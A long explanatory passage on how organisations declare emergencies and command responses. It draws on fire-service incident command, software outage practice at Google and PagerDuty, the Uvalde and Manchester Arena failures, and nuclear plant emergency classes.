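Automatic expiry limits how long a declaration stays in force. A tornado warning specifies how long it is valid, so it lapses without anyone having to admit a mistake. This works because the danger passes at a roughly predictable time. Public alerts without an end time can be awkward to withdraw. In 2018, for example, Hawaii took 38 minutes to send a correction to a false missile alert. From 2002 to 2011, the United States graded the threat of terrorism on a five-colour scale whose levels had no expiry date. Officials moved the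 national level between yellow and orange several times but never used the two lowest colours.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee that an emergency will end, either. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president's national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it for more than four decades. An expiry date means that whoever wants to continue the emergency has to act, but that is easy if renewal takes one signature and nobody asks for evidence.

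For an outage, reviewing the severity level at a fixed time is safer than ending it automatically. If Larkbill had closed every SEV-2 half an hour after the service recovered, Dana and Omar would have gone back to bed at 04:00, fifteen minutes before customer support reported the missing invoices. It would have taken Omar a minute to follow a rule that made him state at 04:00 why the level should stay up, and let it lapse only if he had no reason. PagerDuty changed commanders every four hours during its long night, mainly so that people could rest. A change of commander is a natural time for such a review, because the new commander has to hear the reasons anyway and did not choose the level.

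### When the measures do harm

Early declaration suits the kind of incident software firms adopted it for. If the declaration is mistaken, a few people lose some sleep, and the commander can end the response with one message. Responders can also often fix the problem quickly, for example by reversing an update. Early declaration suits public warnings less well, because the audience is large, the people harmed by a false alarm had no part in the decision, and a retraction may not reach everyone who heard the warning. It fails when a severity level automatically triggers measures that do serious damage.

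Suppose a SEV-1 requires Larkbill to take its whole service offline to protect customers' data. The shutdown costs $100,000 and saves $250,000 if the data really are in danger, so the threshold for going offline is a 40% probability of danger. If the shutdown has only an even chance of protecting the data (*r* = 0.5), the threshold rises to 80%, and if it also cost more than $125,000, even certain danger would not justify it. "Always Assume The Worst" is bad advice when the response costs this much relative to what it might save.

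A milder form of the same conflict already exists at PagerDuty, where a higher level permits riskier steps. An engineer who declares a higher level because she doesn't know how bad things are could therefore gain permission for a dangerous restart. Google calls its quick remedies "blunt instruments" that may disrupt other parts of a service, but it recommends them for outages that responders have already confirmed.

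The solution is to give each measure its own probability threshold. Suppose waking the responders costs $5,000 and saves $250,000 if the incident is real, and going offline costs $100,000 and saves another $250,000. The threshold is then 2% for waking the responders and 40% for going offline. If one declaration triggers both, the combined threshold is 21%, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. At a probability of 10%, Dana would let Omar sleep when she should wake him. At 30%, she would shut down a service that is probably fine, when waking Omar would have been enough and he might have found out within the hour whether the data were in danger.

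## What an incident commander may decide

A firm that sets a separate threshold for each measure must still decide who may order it. Omar reversed an update on his own judgement. He could also have taken Larkbill's whole service offline only if the firm had authorised its commanders to do that. Software firms adopted the role of incident commander from American fire agencies, which have been settling questions like this for half a century.

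### The fires of 1970

Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, hot, dry winds drove 17 major wildfires across half a million acres of southern California. The fires killed 16 people and destroyed nearly 700 buildings. In *FIRESCOPE*, a report for the U.S. Forest Service, Chase (1980) judged that the fire services cooperated well but lacked the means to do it effectively. Nobody had a current picture of all the fires, so officials struggled to decide which ones should get the scarce crews and engines. Units on the fire line used many radio frequencies and crowded them with traffic. The agencies also had different terms, procedures and ways of organising a response.

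Chapman writes in *Mastering Outages with Incident Command for DevOps* (2019) that a commander who radioed for a "truck", expecting hoses and a water tank, might get a ladder truck from a department that used the word differently. Increment's *Embrace your inner incident commander* (2021) describes engines from different departments passing each other on the road, each heading for a fire that was closer to the other's base.

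Congress responded by funding research. A House subcommittee recommended $900,000 and wanted the team in Riverside, California, to concentrate on mapping fires from the air. The researchers and the fire agencies soon concluded that better maps would not be enough. In 1972 the Forest Service, two state agencies and four city and county fire departments began a joint programme called FIRESCOPE, which designed two systems. The Incident Command System (ICS) organises the people at one incident. The Multiagency Coordination System shares out crews and equipment when several incidents need the same ones.

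No agency had to give up its legal powers. Under the design that Chase describes, each kept full command within its own territory unless it expressly agreed otherwise, and the coordination system had no operational authority. Even so, the partners never reached consensus on several important details, such as the radio system.

According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, its partners agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and used parts of ICS at several wildfires in 1978. California's forestry department adopted it in 1980. In 1981 the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which links federal and state fire agencies, accepted a recommendation to develop it for the whole country. By then fire departments were increasingly using it for other emergencies.

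The federal government made ICS part of a wider national scheme after the attacks of September 2001. A presidential directive of February 2003 ordered the creation of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), and the Department of Homeland Security issued the system on 1 March 2004, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in *National Incident Management System* (2008). Federal departments must use NIMS, and a field guide from Union County notes that other bodies must adopt it to receive federal preparedness money. The FEMA Review Council's report of May 2026 would preserve NIMS standards, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026).

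### How one person runs a large response

Suppose a fire captain and her crew are the first to reach a burning field. She must take command and size up the incident, which means finding out how large the fire is, who is in danger and what help she needs. FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview*, part of its current training in ICS, makes this the duty of whoever arrives first.

The captain is at first responsible for everything, from directing the hoses to ordering more water. She hands over a function when she can no longer manage it. Under a rule in FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006), any function without its own staff falls to the next level up. If the captain appoints nobody to order supplies, she remains responsible for ordering them and can't assume that a colleague is doing it.

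A large response has four main sections under the commander. Operations directs the crews who fight the fire. Planning gathers information and prepares the next plan. Logistics provides food, fuel, equipment and communications, and finance and administration tracks costs and working hours. The commander can open one section without the others and close it when its work is done.

Each responder reports to exactly one supervisor, a rule called unity of command. It prevents two chiefs from sending the same firefighter to two places. When one agency sends crews to help another, the crews generally stay under their own supervisors, who take direction from the agency responsible for the fire. Unified command is a different arrangement, in which several organisations jointly set an incident's objectives.

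ICS also limits how many people each supervisor directs (the span of control). FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* recommends five as a guideline, because the right number depends on the task, the hazards and the distances between people. With a span of five, a commander with one layer of supervisors can direct 30 people (five supervisors with five people each). A second layer raises the total to 155, and a third to 780. A fire with 500 people in operations therefore needs three layers between the commander and the crews.

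The commander steers all these people mainly by setting objectives. FEMA wants objectives to be measurable, time-limited and within the commander's authority. In its example, a crashed lorry is leaking hazardous material near a river. The objective is to stop the material from spreading into the river by 18:00, the strategy is to use barriers, and the tactic is to build a dam of absorbent material between the lorry and a creek. The commander chooses the objective and the strategy, and the operations section, if there is one, chooses the tactic. A commander with a full staff therefore makes fewer detailed decisions than the captain in the burning field.

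On larger incidents, the objectives go into a written Incident Action Plan, which also sets out who is responsible for each task, how people will communicate and what to do if somebody is hurt. A plan covers one operational period, often a 12-hour shift on a big fire. The next period needs a new plan, so the commander has to decide again what the response should achieve.

Command passes to someone else only through a formal step. According to FEMA, a commander keeps the authority until the incident ends, a relief commander takes over, or the responsible official removes the commander for just cause. The official should also specify in advance what the commander must achieve before handing over. Software firms have copied this formality. At Google, the outgoing commander must tell the successor explicitly that command has passed, and must stay on the call until the successor confirms it. PagerDuty's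 *Incident Commander* adds that command does not change just because a more qualified person arrives.

### Incident types

ICS grades incidents from Type 5, the simplest, to Type 1, the most complex. As with severity levels in software, a lower number is more serious, but the two scales measure different things. An incident's type depends on how hard it is to manage, according to FEMA's *Incident Complexity Guide*. A car fire can be a Type 5 incident even if it kills the driver, because one crew can put it out within an hour.

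A Type 5 incident needs at most six people and no written plan. FEMA's examples are a vehicle fire, an injured person and a police traffic stop. A Type 4 incident needs several crews or vehicles but usually lasts no longer than one operational period. A Type 1 incident requires national resources and a written plan for every operational period. It often has more than 500 people in operations and usually more than 1,000 in total, according to the State of Indiana's *Incident Complexity*. HSToday's *Implementing a New Model for Management of Large Wildland Fire Incidents* reports that the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 has become less important for wildfires, because the same teams are now meant to serve both.

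Under the federal standard in the National Interagency Fire Center's *Incident Management and Response* (2023), a risk and complexity assessment determines a wildfire's type. The center's guidelines leave the decision to the agency administrator, the official responsible for the land or jurisdiction, while the commander's role is to request more oversight when needed. The U.S. Forest Service's *Delegation of Authority for Type 3, 4 and 5 Incidents* (2024) is a letter from a forest supervisor to commanders in one California forest. It tells them to request the next level of oversight if their assessment "and/or intuition" suggests it, so they do not need proof before asking for help.

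### Where the authority comes from

A commander's authority comes either from existing laws and policies or from a delegation of authority, in which the responsible official states what the commander may decide. FEMA says a fire chief at a burning house probably needs no delegation, because commanding such incidents is part of the job. A commander needs one when the incident is outside their jurisdiction or goes beyond their existing powers, or when the law requires one. The official may delegate orally, though FEMA prefers writing, and remains ultimately responsible for the incident.

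The National Interagency Fire Center's *Delegation of Authority*, the federal template for wildfires, gives a commander full authority over the people, equipment and spending directly associated with one named incident. The commander signs to accept it. In Oregon, the elected board of Lane County delegated authority through an order, *In the Matter of Approving the Delegation of Authority/Incident Commander*. It gives a commander full authority over firefighting on certain rural lands, but only within the law and under the direction of the State Fire Marshal and the county administrator.

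The 2024 letter from the U.S. Forest Service is more detailed. Rachel Birkey, supervisor of Shasta-Trinity National Forest, signed it on 20 June. It applies to every qualified commander assigned to a Type 3, 4 or 5 incident there until another letter replaces it, so a commander can start work on a new fire without waiting for a signature. Birkey gives commanders full authority to supervise the firefighting but reserves some measures for others.

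| Measure | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| Delaying, changing or withdrawing firefighting that cannot be done safely | The commander |
| Ordering items needed to meet the incident's objectives | The commander |
| Replacing an item worth up to $500 | The commander on Type 3 incidents; a chief officer on Types 4 and 5 |
| Replacing an item worth more than $500 | The incident business advisor or an agency administrator |
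| Using fire retardant in a wilderness area | The commander, where an approved response card for the area allows it; otherwise an agency administrator |
| Using more retardant or motorised equipment in a wilderness area after the first attack has failed | An agency administrator |
| Using bulldozers in a wilderness area | The Regional Forester |
| Signing agreements to secure more firefighting resources | Nobody commanding a Type 3, 4 or 5 incident |

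Under Birkey's division, the commander alone decides whether to send a crew towards a fire but needs approval to replace a $600 pump, even though sending the crew is far more dangerous. The commander decides about the crew because those decisions cannot wait and the commander is best placed to make them. Most of the measures that need approval spend public money, commit the agency to a contract or damage protected land, and somebody else will have to answer for those effects after the fire is out.

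Two of Birkey's instructions could conflict. She allows commanders to override constraints that protect nature when lives may be in danger, but she requires the Regional Forester's approval for bulldozers in wilderness and states no exception. If only a bulldozer could reach a trapped crew, a commander would presumably send it and explain later. A written exception would still be better, because nobody would have time to interpret a letter in that situation.

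A reorganisation can also change who may delegate authority. Forest Service chief Tom Schultz has since moved all the agency's fire and aviation authorities to a deputy chief, according to Sierra Wave. The U.S. Wildland Fire Service, which is unifying firefighting within the Interior Department, issued its own standards for assigning authority in 2026, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *New guidance clarifies authority within unified wildland fire operations* (2026).

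### What software firms kept

Software teams borrowed quite directly from the fire service. Chapman, who developed an incident management protocol at Google, had volunteered in emergency services for years, including as a search and rescue pilot. The roles Crume and colleagues describe at Google (commander, operations lead and communications lead) are a few of those in the Incident Command System (ICS). An older account by Google adds a planning lead, who files bug reports, arranges handovers, orders dinner and tracks temporary changes so that someone can undo them later. As in a fire, the commander keeps every role they have not delegated.

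Google explains the commander's purpose with an invented outage. Mary, the engineer on call, is trying to repair failing data centres and phones a colleague, Josephine, for help. Josephine phones Malcolm, who is sure he knows the answer. He changes the system without telling Mary, and the remaining servers crash. In a second version, Mary starts by asking Sabrina to take command. Sabrina tells everyone who joins to put Mary's tasks first and to keep Mary informed of anything else they do, and she asks for Mary's view before calling Josephine. Sabrina doesn't need to know how to repair the servers, because she decides who works on them and how they coordinate. Only the operations team may change the system during an incident, a rule that would have stopped Malcolm.

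Software firms did not need most of ICS. The full system has 36 named roles, by Increment's count. Google's short list includes no finance section, presumably because outages rarely involve expenses such as hiring aircraft or feeding a thousand people. Instead of writing a formal plan for each period, the commander updates a shared document throughout the incident.

Firms did keep the limit on how many people one person directs. O'Reilly's *Scaling the Incident Response* sets it at five to seven and says that a conference call with 30 people can quickly lose focus. When a response is complicated, PagerDuty's commanders appoint someone to lead a smaller team, investigate one problem and report back after a set time, such as 20 minutes. They also give each task to a named person, because when a request begins "Can someone", everyone may wait for somebody else to do it.

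### The commander and the chief executive

At PagerDuty the incident commander outranks everyone else on the call, whatever the commander's normal job, and even an intern can qualify. Trainees follow a working commander for at least a week, then take the lead for at least another week with that commander ready to step in. Commanders don't need deep technical knowledge, and they may not examine logs or make repairs themselves while in command.

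Before acting, the commander states the proposal and asks whether anyone strongly objects. PagerDuty prefers this to asking whether everyone agrees, because that question makes people talk over each other and leaves quiet people unheard. The commander listens to the objections, but the commander's decision is final. PagerDuty also tells commanders that a wrong decision is better than none. This advice is sensible for a repair the team can reverse, but much less so for deleting data or shutting down a hospital's computers.

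Senior managers can disrupt a response without giving any orders. Chapman describes a vice president who joins the responders' chat and asks what is going on. The engineers stop working to answer because the vice president decides their bonuses. Chapman advises executives to message the commander privately instead.

PagerDuty uses the term "executive swoop" for when an executive countermands the incident commander. Under its procedure, the commander asks, "Do you wish to take over command?" If the executive agrees, the commander announces the change to everyone on the call, and the executive becomes the incident commander. If the executive declines, the commander asks for no further interruptions and may remove the executive from the call, even if that person is the chief executive.

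This procedure protects unity of command more than it protects the commander. An executive can overrule an intern by saying yes, and the script does not check whether the executive has trained for the job. But engineers never have to choose between two people giving orders, and an executive who wants to make one decision must accept responsibility for all of them.

The larger difference from the fire service is that PagerDuty's page on the commander's role, unlike Birkey's table, sets no spending limit and reserves no measures for anyone else. Firms may see little need for such limits when most repairs can be undone and an executive can be reached quickly by phone. But a commander with no written limits may hesitate over a drastic step, or take one the firm would not have approved.

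Larkbill could avoid this with a short written delegation. Omar might have authority to reverse any update and switch off any single feature, but need the chief technology officer's approval to take the whole service offline. The delegation should also name somebody to decide if she cannot be reached. FEMA's sample letter has a space for such a representative, and naming one would be at least as useful to a firm whose outages start at 02:00.

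### Commanding without setting the level

At a wildfire, the commander runs the response and the agency administrator decides its type. Software firms can divide the work similarly. Chapman recommends that the engineer who receives the alert decide whether it needs a full response and then work on the fault, while another person takes command. Dana and Omar divided their work this way at Larkbill.

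Declaring a severity level and commanding the response call for different knowledge. Whoever declares the level must judge what the evidence implies about the fault and its effects, while the commander must keep people working together. PagerDuty's rule against debating the level before the postmortem applies to executives too. If an executive asks whether an incident is really a SEV-1, the commander replies that the team is treating it as one and moves on.

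A firm that allows the level to change during an incident must also decide who may change it. When customer support reported the missing invoices at 04:15, someone at Larkbill had to consider raising the outage to SEV-1. If Omar can do this himself, the firm loses no time. But if a higher level permits riskier repairs, as it does at PagerDuty, he would also be extending his own powers. If only an executive can raise the level, she provides a check on his judgement, but the firm loses the time it takes to wake her. Larkbill could also let Omar raise the level at once and require the executive's approval only for the most damaging measures.

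Fire commanders have the opposite incentive. Each type has its own qualification standards, and Birkey's letter does not cover Types 2 and 1, so a commander who asks to move a fire up from Type 3 may be asking for a replacement. A proud commander might wait too long to ask, which is a good reason to let the administrator raise the type without being asked.

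## How well single command has worked

Fire agencies and software firms appoint one commander because they expect one person to act faster and more coherently than a committee or a leaderless crowd of responders. These are separate claims. A disaster in which nobody took charge is evidence that responders need some leadership, but not that one leader does better than two who share the work.

### Why fair comparisons are rare

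Simply comparing incidents that had a commander with incidents that did not would be misleading. Suppose Larkbill has ten bad outages and forty small ones a year. Without a commander, each bad outage would last eight hours and each small one lasts an hour. Larkbill appoints commanders only for the bad outages, and they cut each to six hours. The commanders save 20 hours a year, yet the outages they run last six times as long as the others.

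Larkbill could test single command more fairly by randomly choosing which moderate outages get a commander, but fire chiefs can't reasonably do that with house fires. American agencies that work without ICS are also hard to find, since federal preparedness money depends on using it. ICS includes much more than a single commander, so the commander may deserve only part of the credit when a response goes well.

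Researchers therefore rely mostly on case studies and users' opinions. Cole (2000), in *The Incident Command System*, reported how practitioners in California judged the system after 25 years. *Emergency Incident Management*, a later study of fire and emergency services, examined how satisfied staff were with their system and whether it helped or hindered flexibility. People who have spent their whole career under one system know which parts of it they find useful, but they have seldom seen how the same fire would have gone under another. Public inquiries are far more detailed, but governments rarely order one after a response that went well.

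### Fires, collapsed buildings and hurricanes

Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a large county fire department in California to find out how a hierarchy with so many rules could cope with fast-changing fires. They built their explanation from interviews and observation rather than starting with a hypothesis to test. They found the department quite flexible. Officers added parts of the structure only when a fire required them, and people switched roles during an incident. If a plan was failing, officers could pull everyone back and switch to a new one. Firefighters could also improvise within limits, provided they kept others informed.

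In the department studied, the right to decide could move to whoever knew most about the problem, even someone junior, while the formal ranks stayed as they were. This answers the objection that a hierarchy can't adapt. It also makes the department's success weak evidence for having one person decide everything, because its commanders didn't do that. The study covers a single department whose members had trained together and fought fires regularly, so it can't show how well strangers would do the same.

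In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined nine disasters that involved FEMA's urban search and rescue teams, which specialise in finding people in collapsed buildings. They concluded that ICS works best when its users already belong to one community, when the work is routine for them, and when few new groups or unfamiliar tasks appear. A trained rescue team at a collapsed building comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, unlike the mix of volunteers, charities and federal agencies in a flooded city. They predicted that the federal attempt to make ICS the organising principle for all disaster management "probably will not succeed as intended".

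*The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2008) explains why adding organisations makes command harder. It treats a disaster response as a network of organisations that depend on each other but answer to different superiors. ICS puts a temporary hierarchy on top of this network. The organisations keep their own powers and loyalties, so they share authority in some matters and fight over it in others, and the commander depends on trust as well as formal rank. After the attack on the Pentagon in 2001, the local fire department could command a response that included federal agencies partly because the main participants had trained together. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, far more organisations took part, many of them hardly knew ICS, and several rival commands emerged.

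In *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, a report for practitioners, Moynihan questions the usual choice between hierarchies and networks, since a large response needs some of each. His cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of command. Katrina, for example, was a much bigger disaster than the Pentagon attack and would have been hard to manage under any arrangement. But Moynihan found that familiarity matters, and so did Buck and colleagues using different cases, which makes the finding more credible.

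Command can also be harder when responders don't yet understand the problem. A fire crew generally knows how to put out a fire, whereas officials facing a new disease have to learn how it spreads while they respond. The IBM Center for the Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried to adapt ICS to such emergencies. *Naturalistic observations of multiteam interaction networks* (2023), which recorded how members of crisis teams interact, warns that standard descriptions of these teams may not be enough to train or evaluate people who have to manage information together. An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but a responder may urgently need an answer from someone in another branch.

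### Uvalde

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. American School & University's *Uvalde Review* (2024) reports that police confronted and killed him 77 minutes after the first officers arrived. By the end, 376 officers had come to the school, according to Katie Couric Media's *Key Takeaways From the Department of Justice’s Uvalde Report*.

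The school district's small police department had a written active-shooter plan that made its chief the commander. The chief, Pete Arredondo, was among the first to arrive. He later told a Texas House committee that he had been responding as a police officer and had not named himself commander. He stayed in the hallway near the classrooms without his radios, so he could not hear dispatchers or direct the officers outside. Nobody set up an effective command post to pool information. According to VOA, children made panicked emergency calls while officers waited in the hallway, until a team led by the U.S. Border Patrol broke in.

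The U.S. Justice Department published its review of the response in January 2024. According to Texas Standard, its investigators judged that Arredondo had been the de facto commander, regardless of what he called himself. They criticised him for neither setting up a command structure nor directing officers to enter the classrooms. They also blamed the leaders of the city police, the county sheriff's office and the state police, who like the school district's police "demonstrated no urgency" about doing so. The Texas committee had made a similar criticism in July 2022, finding that senior officers from other agencies could see the chaos but did not point out that a command post was missing or offer to set one up.

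The Justice Department considered the most significant failure to be that officers came to treat the gunman as a barricaded suspect, someone police can surround and wait out, when they should have recognised at once that he was an active shooter and kept pushing into the classrooms. If Arredondo had formally taken command while he believed the gunman was barricaded, the response might have been better organised, but officers might still have waited just as long.

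Since the Columbine school shooting of 1999, American police training has taught the first officers to go straight towards an active shooter, with or without a commander. The officers who arrived first therefore needed permission to act alone more than they needed orders. A commander became more useful later, when hundreds of people had arrived and the calls from inside the classrooms should have changed everyone's view of the situation.

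The plan also named a commander without ensuring that he knew he was commanding or that anyone noticed when he was not. Better tactics would not have fixed this. FEMA's rule that the first person to arrive takes command has the same weakness if that person says nothing. A plan could require the commander to announce by radio within, say, five minutes that he has taken command, and require the next most senior officer to take over if no announcement comes.

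### Manchester Arena

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, the foyer of Manchester Arena in England. The police did have a commander, Inspector Dale Sexton. He was the force duty officer of Greater Manchester Police, who takes initial command of a serious incident from the control room. The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, found that Sexton "quickly became overburdened by the number of tasks he had to undertake". Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022) reports Saunders's finding that this affected who received information, what resources were available and what other commanders decided.

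Sexton did not declare a major incident, which in Britain tells the emergency services that they need special arrangements to respond together. Saunders called this a significant mistake, and other police commanders made it worse. After mistaken reports of gunfire, Sexton did declare Operation Plato, the police's prepared response to a terrorist moving through an area with a gun. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, Saunders considered this declaration correct on the information available. But Sexton did not tell the other emergency services about it, although the force's plan required him to.

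Sexton also failed to keep the declaration under review, according to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*. This mattered because Operation Plato creates a "hot zone" that only specially trained firearms officers may enter, as The Independent explains. Telling the ambulance service about the declaration without checking whether there was a gunman could have kept paramedics away from people who were bleeding to death. Sexton therefore needed to share the declaration quickly and to reconsider it, but he had no capacity to do either.

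Only one paramedic was in the City Room for the first 40 minutes. A police tactical commander did not reach the scene until 52 minutes after the explosion. The services had no shared radio channel for their control rooms and did not gather at one meeting point. Fire crews took more than two hours to arrive, and *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* calls the fire service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective". Sexton's overload can't explain all of this, since the other services' own commanders also made mistakes. According to the journalist Ron Alalouff, one of the inquiry's main conclusions was that better coordination, and less caution in some decisions, might have helped to save one and possibly two of the people who died.

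In November 2016 the police inspectorate warned a senior officer in Manchester that the duty officer could become overwhelmed during a firearms attack. Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on lessons from exercises that could have reduced the duty officer's workload. A more capable duty officer might have done somewhat better that night, but the force had assigned the role too many tasks and had not reduced them.

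This kind of overload can come on suddenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests reach a commander at random times, and the average wait before the commander turns to one is

*W* = *s* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*),

where *s* is the average time a request takes and *ρ* is the share of the commander's time that requests occupy. Suppose each takes two minutes. At 15 requests an hour, *ρ* is 0.5 and the average wait is two minutes. At 27 an hour, *ρ* is 0.9 and the wait is 18 minutes. At 30 an hour or more, the commander never catches up. A deputy who takes half of the 27 requests would reduce the wait to about 1.6 minutes.

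The formula describes long-run averages, and a real emergency changes too quickly to settle into them. It also leaves out the time a commander and deputy spend keeping each other informed. Even so, it explains how a commander who copes well on ordinary nights can fail badly when requests rise to less than twice the usual number.

### The commander as a bottleneck

Laura Maguire, who studies how engineers work together during outages, argues that software firms have copied this weakness from the emergency services. Her 2019 article in ACM Queue begins with an outage that users and engineers noticed. Within seven minutes, the responders had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. Within ten minutes, ten responders were coordinating, had asked three other services' support teams for help and had been in touch with a channel of 4,700 users. A commander who insisted on discussing every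 explanation before anyone tested it would have slowed them down.

Maguire focuses on the costs of coordination, meaning the extra effort and delay of working with other people. To bring in another expert, someone has to work out which skills are missing, find out who is available, contact that person, wait for a reply, brief them and arrange access to the right systems. Each step is normally easy, but during a fast-moving outage these steps fall to the same people who are trying to repair the service.

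In Maguire's account, appointing a commander can make this worse. A commander who follows the technical details closely neglects coordination, while one who concentrates on coordination loses track of the technical situation and then can't tell who should do what. The commander's orders start to lag behind events.

Newcomers also interrupt the main channel to ask what is happening, so some responders move to a private one where they can think. This helps them but leaves everyone else uninformed. Firms often see these side channels as poor discipline and try to stop them. Maguire would rather let small groups split off and make sure their findings reach the others.

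Maguire does not want to abolish the commander, and accepts that the role can suit incidents that are slow, involve few participants or follow a fairly predictable course. In a talk at the QCon London conference, she concluded that incident command should be "A role, not THE role". *How Many Is Too Much?* describes responders who recruit colleagues, take the initiative and cover the commander's tasks when necessary. In *An Organizational Response to Incidents* (2023), Maguire later proposed a model based on this approach, which she calls "followship".

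Her evidence comes from observing outages and reading postmortems, partly through the SNAFU Catchers Consortium, which brings researchers and software companies together. The article in ACM Queue does not report how often a commander held up a response, or compare similar outages with and without one. Its account of how the bottleneck forms is convincing, and she repeatedly observed side channels, but this evidence can't be used to estimate how much time a typical firm loses.

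Defenders of the role reply that a commander who approves every technical step is doing the job badly, because the job is to coordinate and leave technical decisions to specialists. Google and PagerDuty already intend the role to work this way, and PagerDuty's practice of sending a small team away to investigate is close to the arrangement Maguire recommends.

Working without a commander also has drawbacks. Surfing Complexity (2026), a blog on software reliability, points out that coordinating takes more effort as more people are involved. Ten responders who all keep each other informed need 45 links, one for each pair. If nine of them report to the tenth, they need only nine links, but all nine depend on the same person. Whether this arrangement helps depends on how many messages arrive and how quickly the commander can deal with them.

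The defenders' reply answers the complaint about technical decisions better than the complaint about attention. Even a commander who repairs nothing herself, like Google's Sabrina, has to understand the situation well enough to see that the team needs a database expert and that two people are doing the same work. Google's rule that the commander holds every role not yet delegated adds to this load. The rule gives every task an owner, which would have helped at Uvalde, but a commander too busy to delegate keeps every role, much as Sexton did.

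NASA shortened briefings in space shuttle mission control by letting people listen to colleagues who were handling a problem, so they needed little explanation if they had to join in. A software firm could get some of the same benefit from a short, current summary of what the team has ruled out. Maguire notes that newcomers otherwise have to search through a long list of chat messages.

### Which features have support

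The strongest case is for making sure that everyone, including the commander, knows who is in command. Uvalde is one event with several causes, but the lack of a commander kept people from combining what they knew, and the presence of hundreds of armed officers did not make up for it. Appointing a known commander also requires so little that much weaker evidence would justify it.

Manchester provides good evidence for limiting the commander's load, and the inspectorate had identified the danger of overload six months before the attack. The case for a deputy is mostly inferred from that evidence. A second person could have told the ambulance service about Operation Plato, but none of this research measures how much deputies help in general. An organisation could also remove tasks from the commander's role in advance, for example by having a control room clerk pass on every declaration automatically.

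Studies by Moynihan and by Buck and colleagues support practice, since both found that command works better among people who already know the system and each other. But an exercise helps only if somebody acts on what it reveals. Manchester's police had held exercises but left the duty officer's job much as it was. Uvalde's school police had held active-shooter training two months before the attack.

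Other features rest mainly on custom. Nobody has established that one commander does better than a pair who divide the work clearly, or that five is the best number of people for each supervisor. Some rules, such as PagerDuty's rule that commanders may not examine logs, have sensible reasons behind them but little direct evidence. The research does not support using one structure for every incident. Bigley and Roberts found that firefighters succeeded partly by changing their structure during the fire.

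Organizations also settle by custom whether the person who commands should be the one who declares. Within an hour, Sexton had to judge what kind of attack was under way, announce that judgment, reconsider it and run the police response. The Manchester force could have divided these jobs, as Larkbill did between Dana and Omar, by making one officer responsible for Operation Plato and for telling the other services, and another for sending police to the arena.

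## Who may declare an emergency

When someone with the right to declare an emergency does so, other people immediately acquire new duties and permissions. They keep these until somebody ends the declaration, even if it was a mistake. By contrast, a caller who tells the police that a man is shooting people only makes a claim, which is right or wrong. When Inspector Sexton declared Operation Plato in Manchester, there was no gunman, but the declaration still took effect.

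An organisation can give the right to declare an emergency to a person who commands nobody, as Larkbill did with Dana. It can also make declaring a duty, for example by requiring an operator to declare an emergency when a gauge passes a set mark. A failure to declare is then easier to judge afterwards, because an operator who waits past the mark has broken a rule, while an engineer who is only permitted to declare can wait another hour without breaking one.

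Software firms let almost anyone on staff declare an emergency. American nuclear plants make one officer on each shift responsible for declaring one. At the World Health Organization, a single official decides after hearing from experts, and in American natural disasters the president decides.

### Anyone on the staff

Any employee at PagerDuty or GitLab may declare an incident. Employees judge for themselves whether a problem meets the severity definitions, and neither firm's published rules set a deadline for declaring. A declaration automatically pages on-call staff, and at PagerDuty the incident commander ends the response.

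Letting anyone declare an incident suits software firms because a needless declaration does little harm and the first person to notice a fault may be a support clerk. But it also leaves no particular person at fault when an incident goes undeclared. Nobody declared an incident during the 13 days of the Google Home fault.

### The officer on shift at a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants leave much less to individual initiative. Regulations require every plant's emergency plan to contain a standard set of emergency classes and action levels, according to *RG 1.101*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (the federal agency that licenses reactors). Most of the detail comes from *NEI 99-01 (Revision 6)* (2012), a document from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. "Alert" is the name of one of the four classes, not a signal from a monitor.

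| Class | What has happened | Dose beyond the site that triggers it | What the declaration is for | How the plant ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | A potential loss of safety, or a security threat | None; a release at twice the plant's permitted limit for an hour is enough | Bringing the plant's staff to readiness | Terminates it |
| Alert | An actual or potential substantial loss of safety | 10 millirem | Having emergency staff ready and giving outside authorities current information | Downgrades or terminates it |
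| Site Area Emergency | Actual or likely major failures of equipment that protects the public | 100 millirem | Staffing emergency centres, sending out monitoring teams and putting evacuation staff at their posts | Downgrades or terminates it; after long-term damage to the plant, terminates it and enters recovery |
| General Emergency | Actual or imminent severe damage to the reactor core, with possible loss of containment | 1,000 millirem | Starting prearranged measures to protect the public | Terminates it and enters recovery |

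The average American receives 1,000 millirem from all sources in just over a year and a half. Each dose threshold is ten times the one below it, and the highest matches the level at which the Environmental Protection Agency advises protecting the public.

A plant can also reach an emergency class before any radiation escapes. Three barriers keep radioactive material away from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the system that holds the cooling water, and the containment building. The plant is in an Alert if either the cladding or the cooling system is lost or threatened. It is in a Site Area Emergency if any two of the three barriers are lost or threatened, and in a General Emergency if two are lost and the third is lost or threatened.

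Each plant translates these conditions into emergency action levels, which are observable thresholds set in advance. For example, losing all alternating-current power for more than 15 minutes while the reactor is hot is a Site Area Emergency. A nuclear operator usually compares a reading with a number, whereas Dana had to decide whether 1,600 businesses counted as "many customers".

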